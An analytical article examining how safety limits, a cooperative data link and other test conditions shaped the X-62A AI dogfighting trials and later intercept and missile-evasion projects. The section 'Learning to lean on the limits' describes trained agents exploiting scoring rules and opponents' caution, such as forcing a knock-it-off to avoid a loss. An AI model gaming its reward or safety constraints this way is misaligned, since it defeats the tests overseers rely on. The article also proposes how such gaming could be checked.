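The distances aircraft keep from each other give more information about safety than a count of zero violations. Suppose that two teams each fly 40 head-on passes with a 1,000-foot minimum separation. One team's passes average 2,500 feet with a standard deviation of 300, and the other's average 1,400 feet with a standard deviation of 200. If the distances follow a normal distribution, the second team will break the limit on about 2.3 percent of passes but has a 40 percent chance of finishing with no violations. Both teams could then report zero violations, and only the distances would show that the second team flew closer to the limit.

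A team that wants outsiders to be able to judge its safety record should log these items and publish at least the totals:

- Flights and engagements, both started and completed, for each setup and software version.
- Every handover from the agent to a person, with its cause: a planned end, a pilot's decision, a safety trip, a software fault or a call to stop.
- Safety trips by cause, with the limit involved, the agent's command at the time and the position of the other aircraft.
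- The closest approach in each engagement, calculated from both aircraft's recorded positions, with the closure rate several seconds earlier.
- The smallest margin to each limit in each engagement, including altitude, load factor, airspeed and angle of attack.
- Knock-it-off and terminate calls, with who made them and why.
- Rule violations by either aircraft, with separate totals for the training rules and the team's own tighter limits.

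The XQ-58A is a useful model for recording handovers. Its protections distinguished between an automatic cut-off by the aircraft, an agent switching itself off and a remote pilot disabling the agent, and the system reported the reason for each automatic cut-off. Bowers and Thomas also found that the agent was not always in control when the aircraft was in "autonomy mode". A log should therefore record whose commands the aircraft was following at each moment, so that time when the agent was not flying is not counted as safe AI flying.

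*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* shows that a team can publish much of this for the X-62A. It plots altitude and load factor against their limits, so readers can decide whether to call the small g overshoots violations. For one run, the plots also show when the pilot took over and ended the test.

Those flights involved no combat tactics, and Hefron cited classification when he declined to release the dogfight results. Publishing the number of trips and the margins, as percentages of each limit, would reveal much less than publishing the win rate. If even those are too sensitive, the team can give the full log to independent reviewers with clearance and publish the reviewers' findings.

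Publishing the full safety record also protects the safety pilots. If a programme advertises only that nobody had to take over, the next pilot has a reason to wait a second longer before disconnecting the agent.

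## What the limits kept out of the test

The clean safety record covers only the fights that the limits allowed. Each limit narrowed the test, as did choices the team made for reasons other than safety. Most of these restrictions handicapped the agent, but the biggest one helped it, because it never had to find its opponent.

### Close gun attacks and head-on shots

A gun does more damage at short range, so a minimum distance between aircraft rules out the most damaging shots. In the AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020, the simulated gun worked from 3,000 feet down to 500, and its damage per second rose as the range fell. If that rise was linear, an attacker closing at a constant speed from 3,000 feet to 500 did 36 percent of its damage inside 1,000 feet. The 1,000-foot knock-it-off criterion that Shield AI lists would have prevented that 36 percent.

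In practice an attacker gives up more damage, because it has to stop shooting early enough to turn away. U.S. Air Force training rules for attacks on F-22s require the attacker to stop using weapons by 1,000 feet to stay outside a 500-foot bubble. If the agent needed the same 500-foot margin, it would have had to stop at 1,500 feet and give up 64 percent of the damage on the 2020 scale. The ACE team has not published how it scored gun attacks, so these percentages are only a rough guide.

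The limits kept head-on shots out of the test. The training rules stop head-on gun attacks at 9,000 feet, three times the range at which the 2020 gun began to score, and stop head-on missile attacks before that distance. The agent therefore had nothing to gain by shooting head-on inside 9,000 feet and had to win in the turns after the pass. This ruled out the tactic that Heron's agent used to win in 2020. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the distance rule has a combat reason as well as a safety one, because a jet that destroys its target from a few hundred feet away may fly into the wreckage. The lost tactic was therefore probably worth less than the 2020 scores suggest.

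Col. Valpiani told reporters in 2024 that people need to trust these aircraft "within 500 feet and 1,200 miles an hour of closure apart", according to The War Zone's *Next Big Challenge for AI Dogfighting Is Keeping Track of Enemies*. The much-quoted 1,200 miles per hour was therefore a closure rate. The 500 feet probably describes dogfights in general, because Valpiani was explaining why DARPA chose dogfighting and 500 feet is the ordinary training minimum. Lt. Col. Karlen put the closest nose-to-nose approach in the tests at 2,000 feet.

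### Low altitude and the edge of the envelope

Under the training rules, human pilots may fight without manoeuvring limits down to 5,000 feet above the ground, and may fight "limited" fights down to 300 feet. Shield AI's 10,000-foot floor kept fights at these lower altitudes out of the test.

Fighters turn better in the thicker air at lower altitudes. The slowest speed at which an aircraft can reach its maximum g is about 15 percent lower at 5,000 feet above sea level than at 15,000. At that speed it turns 17 percent faster, in a circle 27 percent smaller. An agent that has learned when to turn at 15,000 feet would have to adjust its timing at 5,000, even though its opponent would also turn better.

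These flights did not show how well an agent judges a pull-out near the actual ground, because dropping 50 feet below the test floor only ends the engagement. The floor does act like the ground in one way, since neither aircraft can escape by diving through it.

The safety trips kept the X-62A away from the edge of the flight envelope. Their limits lie inside what the F-16 can withstand, so the X-62A could not use some angles of attack and control movements that were still available to the other jet. The difference matters most in slow fights, where each pilot raises the nose and tries to fall in behind the other. Nobody has published how far inside the F-16's limits the trips were set, so the size of this handicap is unknown.

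### Fights that stopped early

A knock-it-off call stops the fight, and the data from it, just as the situation gets difficult. In combat the fight would go on, and the agent would have to recover from a bad position or deal with an opponent it had nearly hit. The test could not show how well the agent does either.

Early stops also make win rates hard to interpret. Suppose crews start 40 engagements and stop eight of them, and the agent wins 20 of the remaining 32. It has won 63 percent of the completed fights, but its rate over all 40 could be from 50 to 70 percent, depending on how the other eight would have ended. Because crews stop the fights that have become too close, too low or too confusing, those eight are not a random sample.

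"Limited" fights leave out even more because they end when the aircraft swap roles, which is when a defending agent has succeeded. A team that flew only limited fights in the early defensive setups would learn whether the agent could escape an attack, but not whether it could exploit the escape. The ACE team has not published which categories of fight it flew.

### How the agent knew where the F-16 was

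In September 2023 the F-16 transmitted its own position to the X-62A. Lt. Col. Hefron told reporters that the team had added pods to both aircraft, creating a data link that carried the F-16's state information to the X-62A. The X-62A's systems then put that information in the agents' observation space, the set of numbers that an agent receives at each step. In December 2022 the opponents were simulated, so the computer that generated them could supply their positions directly.

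The X-62A had no sensors of its own that could follow an opponent in every direction. Hefron said the team had planned a data link from the start because it expected perception to be difficult. According to The War Zone, a radar in the nose covers only a cone ahead of the aircraft, all-round cameras don't show distance, and tracks from outside sources can merge when aircraft are very close.

Officials described the quality of the data differently. Valpiani spoke of "perfect state data", while Hefron said that "there is still noise in that data" and that it was less clean than in a simulation. Hefron's description is more specific, and more plausible for a radio link between two moving jets. The size of the errors is not public, but even small ones would matter for shooting. If the reported position is 50 feet off to the side, the agent's aim at 3,000 feet is off by about 1 degree, enough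 to put the target at the edge of the gun cone used in 2020. At 1,000 feet, the same position error puts the aim off by almost 3 degrees.

Even with this noise, the data link removed one of the hardest parts of a dogfight for the agent, which is keeping sight of the opponent. Pilots say "lose sight, lose the fight". As long as the link worked, the agent could not lose track of the F-16, even when the F-16 was behind it, under its nose or in the sun. The F-16 pilot had to look back over a shoulder under high g to get the same information.

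The team had a good reason for this choice. Valpiani said testers want to isolate variables and then widen the conditions slowly, and that even with good data the X-62A behaved differently from the simulations in many ways. If the agent had also used new sensors, engineers would have struggled to tell bad flying from bad sensing. The researchers whose small interceptor failed its first flights had that problem and went back to a virtual target to solve it.

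### The opponent and the weapons

The human opponent flew an F-16, the same type the X-62A was imitating. Valpiani considered this an advantage because the Air Force understands the tactics and typical human errors in a fight between two F-16s, so testers can see how an agent's errors differ. However, the dogfights provide no evidence about a fight against a faster or more agile aircraft.

The agent fought one opponent at a time. The training rules allow up to eight aircraft in the same visual engagement but forbid three-sided fights. A second enemy changes the tactics, because a long turning fight with one aircraft leaves a pilot exposed to the other.

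The F-16 pilots presumably attended a briefing with the X-62A's crew, since the training rules require one before practice fights, and they had to follow the same rules as the agent. An enemy would not announce its arrival, keep to the right in a head-on pass or give up a shot to stay 500 feet away.

The tests almost certainly required clear weather too. The rules require it for unlimited fights, and at night they ban gun attacks except in controlled exercises, where the defender flies a restricted set of manoeuvres. The people in both jets needed to see each other. An agent with a data link would have lost little in cloud or darkness, so this restriction may have excluded conditions in which it had an advantage.

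No one fired a real weapon. The rules for simulated gun attacks generally require an empty gun or one the ground crew has made safe, and the X-62A had no gun. Simulated shots work exactly as the scoring formula defines them, whereas real guns jam, their rounds spread, and a damaged opponent may keep fighting.

### Which limits also bind human pilots

The table lists what the test left out and how firmly public sources support each item. The last column shows whether the same restriction applies to human pilots in ordinary training.

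| Missing from the test | What removed it | Evidence | Same for human pilots in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun attacks inside 1,000 feet | Knock-it-off distance | Limit documented; its use in September 2023 inferred | Partly: the ordinary minimum is 500 feet |
| Head-on shots inside 9,000 feet | Training rules | Rule documented; its use for the agent inferred | Yes |
| Fights between 5,000 and 10,000 feet | Knock-it-off altitude | Floor documented; whether it is above ground or sea level unknown | No |
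| Fights below 5,000 feet | Knock-it-off altitude | Floor documented; its use in September 2023 inferred | Partly: humans may fly limited fights there |
| Edge of the flight envelope | Safety trips | Trips documented; how much they removed unknown | No |
| What follows a stopped fight | Knock-it-off and terminate calls | Procedure documented; number of stopped fights unknown | Yes |
| Night and bad weather | Training rules | Inferred | Mostly |
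| Opponents who ignore the rules | Briefings and training rules | Inferred | Yes |
| Several opponents at once | Choice of test | Documented | No |
| Real weapons | Simulated shots | Documented | Yes, with rare exceptions |
| Finding and tracking the opponent | Data link | Documented | No |
| Jamming and false sensor readings | Choice of test | Absence documented | No |

Restrictions marked "yes" keep a comparison with human pilots fair in that both sides fight under them, but they can still favour one side. Human fighter pilots train for years without head-on gun attacks, so the ban doesn't take away a tactic they are used to. It did take away the best tactic an AI had found in simulation.

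The wider separation and higher floor were specific to this test, but they stopped the fight for both aircraft and so restricted both pilots. The safety trips and the data link applied only to the X-62A. The trips kept the agent from using the aircraft's full capability, while the link gave it information that the F-16 pilot had to work to get. Even if the Air Force published the win rate, nobody could use it to separate these two effects from the agent's skill.

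### Whether it mattered who won

Officials say the win rate was not the point. Hefron told Breaking Defense and other outlets that asking who won the dogfights "doesn't necessarily capture the nuance" of the tests. Valpiani said dogfighting suited the programme because it is dangerous but well understood, and has written safety rules that testers can compare an agent against. Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, said in DARPA's video that dogfighting was "the problem to solve" so that the team could start testing AI in the air.

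Most of the missing conditions barely weaken this position, because a team trying to show it can safely test an unproven agent should start with a known opponent, good data and wide margins. But Gray went further and said that every lesson applies to every task people might give an autonomous system. The lessons about loading software, safety trips and buildup probably do carry over, but lessons about how an agent flies depend on the conditions in which it flew. Hefron made a similar point when he compared the agent to a self-driving car that does well on a closed test track and then fails in downtown San Francisco.

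Search, an Air Force test pilot of remotely piloted aircraft, made a sharper criticism in 2025, writing that the X-62A does not include real-world sensors, contested environments, non-cooperative adversaries or missions beyond air-to-air combat. He wrote that the agent received "all requisite data from the adversary", whereas real sensors could produce megabits of raw readings per second, which someone has to turn into a usable picture. Search was also presenting his own simulation tool as a cheaper way to explore such problems, so he had a reason to stress the X-62A's gaps. His main point is still sound, because Hefron also describes the agent receiving the adversary's data over a data link.

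Search lists sensor problems that a contested environment would add. Radar warning receivers report threats that do not exist, infrared cameras lose a target that stands out poorly from the sky, and jamming can cut off GPS. Without GPS, an aircraft relies on inertial navigation, which adds up its own movements from a known starting point. Search says this can drift by 0.8 nautical miles an hour or more, which is at least about 400 feet in a five-minute engagement. If two aircraft shared positions over a data link and each drifted 400 feet in opposite directions, the reported distance between them could be wrong by 800 feet, more than the ordinary minimum separation. A data link like the one used in 2023 would therefore be vulnerable to jamming even if the opponent were willing to share its position.

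In a small experiment in his paper, Search had a conventional autopilot fly a simulated F-16 past enemy missile sites to a goal. The same autopilot and aircraft succeeded reliably with a correct list of the sites and only some of the time with an outdated one. Search built the scenario within a week and it is far simpler than a dogfight, but it shows that good results with perfect data may not hold when the data is worse.

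Company claims about win rates need the same caution. In April 2024 Brandon Tseng, the president of Shield AI, told The War Zone, "We win 99.9% of engagements with our fighter jet AI pilot." He called this superhuman, but the article gives no opponents, starting positions or limits for the figure. The figure is very unlikely to come from the X-62A flights, because confirming it would take about 3,000 fights without a loss, and the whole ACE campaign had only 21 flights.

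High win rates for AI agents likely come from simulation, where conditions can make an agent look better than it is. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the AI consistently beat human pilots in simulations that had no rules against overloading the aircraft's structure. A simulated agent may also have perfect data. Win rates also depend on the opponents, since an agent that almost always beats weak ones may still lose often to good ones.

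The best public check on the claim is a remark by Frank Kendall, who flew in the X-62A in May 2024. According to Sandboxx's *The Air Force’s dogfighting AI is already roughly equal in skill*, he said the AI had faced a very good pilot with two or three thousand hours of experience and that it was "roughly an even fight". He thought the AI would have done better against a less experienced pilot. His remark also indicates that the opponent that day was a person, which was unclear from the Air Force Test Center's phrase "a simulated threat".

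Kendall was a passenger on one flight and a supporter of the programme, so his account is an impression rather than a measured result. It is still hard to reconcile with the 99.9 percent figure, unless that figure came from much weaker opponents. If the F-16 was still transmitting its position, an even fight is also less impressive for the AI, because the human pilot did equally well with less information. Copp reported that the flight reached only 5 g, and a gentler fight may have favoured either the AI or the human pilot.

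### Learning to lean on the limits

Limits can also distort a test if the agent learns to depend on them. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that this can happen to agents trained with a filter, the method Hamilton and colleagues used.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) addresses a related concern, that a filter limits what an agent can learn. It proves that an agent can train without taking the filter into account and still, with enough training, perform as well as one trained to account for the safety constraints. But this result only covers performance within the constraints, so an agent that has only fought above 10,000 feet may be the best possible pilot there and still have learned nothing about fighting at 3,000 feet.

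In a dogfight, an agent can learn to exploit its opponents' caution and the scoring rules, as well as rely on a filter. If opponents always level off at the floor, the agent can learn to wait for them there. If they always give way in a head-on pass, it can hold its course and gain position. And if a knock-it-off counts as a draw in training, an agent that is about to lose can improve its score by flying too close to its attacker.

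Engineers can remove that last incentive by scoring a breach as a loss for the aircraft that caused it. The 2020 trials did this for the altitude floor, and some opponents of Lockheed Martin's agent lost simulated fights by descending below it. Under this rule, an agent can learn to win by driving opponents down through the floor. Over real terrain, that tactic works when the fight is low enough, but it fails against an enemy who does not recognise a floor at 10,000 feet.

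The ACE team has not published whether its agents behaved like this. A team could easily check by running the same agent in simulation with the floor raised, lowered and removed, and against opponents who do not give way. If the results change a lot when only the limit moves, the agent has learned to use the limit. Varying the limits at random during training should reduce the problem.

### HAVE REMY: evading missiles near the edge

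Later X-62A projects partly filled some of these gaps, but none repeated the 2023 dogfights with fewer limits. HAVE REMY, which Lockheed Martin announced in February 2026, took agents closer to the edge of the flight envelope. Test Pilot School students defined a scenario that required manoeuvring "at the limits of the VISTA flight-envelope", according to Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026). They flew more than 100 test points over about six flights in the autumn of 2025.

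In each test point the agent had to dodge a simulated missile. Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) says the onboard AI detected the missile, but also that the warning was simulated. Aerospace America describes the agent responding to a simulated missile in a computer-generated environment that the aircraft shared. The agent therefore still received its information ready-made, as in 2023, but it could manoeuvre harder than before.

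HAVE REMY could go further because there was no second aircraft nearby to hit, which made a loss of control or a safety trip in a hard turn much less dangerous. Test teams can explore the edge of the flight envelope against simulated threats in the same way, then bring in another crewed jet only once they know how the agent behaves there.

The envelope was probably the X-62A's own, inside its safety trips, rather than the full F-16 envelope. Crews took over when an agent exceeded safety parameters, so part of the edge of the envelope was still off limits. Nobody has published how often crews took over. The crew's physical tolerance was also a limit. Lt. James Wang, a flight test engineer on the project, called one flight "extremely nauseating", and a crew that feels sick will fly fewer test points.

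The project did not measure how well the agents could survive. Participants told Aerospace America that some of the missiles were impossible to evade and that they wanted to know whether behaviour learned in simulation carried over to the real aircraft. They concluded that it did. To help it carry over, the engineers had trained the agents in simplified simulations whose details varied at random, hoping the real aircraft would fall within the range of variation. Students also gave feedback on monitoring software that compared how the agents flew in the air with how they had flown in simulation.

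The Aviationist points out that pilots evading real missiles also use chaff, flares and jamming. The published accounts of HAVE REMY describe only manoeuvres, so the test probably left out a large part of missile defence.

### HAVE HEAT: a live infrared sensor

HAVE HEAT, flown in April 2026, addressed the gap that Search and Hefron had both described. The X-62A carried Lockheed Martin's Legion Pod, which detects and tracks aircraft by their heat. The pod tracked a real T-38, a two-seat training jet, and passed its data to AI agents, which flew the X-62A into position for intercepts. The agents completed 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). Integration and ground testing took three months.

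The important change from 2023 is that the T-38 did not have to transmit its position to the agent. Lockheed Martin describes the change as a move from simulated target data to live sensor data. That is accurate for the December 2022 flights and HAVE REMY, but less so for the 2023 dogfights, in which a real F-16 transmitted its real position. AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* says, more carefully, that earlier tests relied more heavily on simulated information.

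An intercept is a much easier problem for a sensor than a dogfight. The target is usually ahead of the aircraft and some distance away, so its direction changes slowly. In a turning fight, it can move from ahead of the aircraft to behind it within seconds. An infrared sensor measures direction far better than distance, since a jet two miles away appears at the same angle as one four miles away on the same line of sight. Lockheed Martin has not published how the agent judged range, how often the pod lost its target, or whether the T-38 tried to escape.

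HAVE HOLIDAYS, the other April 2026 programme, tested safety rules meant to keep agents within limits set by their users. It did not add to the kinds of fight that agents had flown.

### Gaps that remain

No published X-62A test combined an agent's own sensors, hard manoeuvring and a human opponent who was trying to win. HAVE REMY included the manoeuvring, HAVE HEAT the sensor, and the 2023 dogfights the opponent. The combination is probably harder than any one of these alone, because violent turns can make a sensor lose its target.

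The Air Force plans to fit the X-62A with a PhantomStrike radar and a modern data link, according to Kohler. The Air Force had earlier requested a radar whose raw data the agents could process and whose beam they could control directly, The Aviationist reports. An agent could then choose where to look, which is part of the skill that the 2023 data link made unnecessary. But a radar in the nose would not let the agent see behind the aircraft. Hefron expected the converted F-16s of the Air Force's VENOM project to be better suited to tests in which an agent has to sense its surroundings.

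Flying the X-62A against simulated opponents could fill some of the other gaps at little risk. A computer-generated enemy can shoot head-on, ignore the rules and pass within 50 feet, while the crew feel only the X-62A's own manoeuvres. The team would lose the surprises that a human opponent brings, but it could test the agent in situations that the separation limits forbid.

Low altitude is harder to replace, because a simulation at 15,000 feet lacks the thick air and nearby ground that matter. A team would have to lower the floor in steps, and each step would take away some of the height the safety pilot relies on. The team would also need a filter or an automatic recovery system that it trusts more than the agent. A simulated dogfight at 1,000 feet may never be worth the risk to two people in a jet. If so, the first evidence on how an agent fights there will have to come from an uncrewed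 aircraft.
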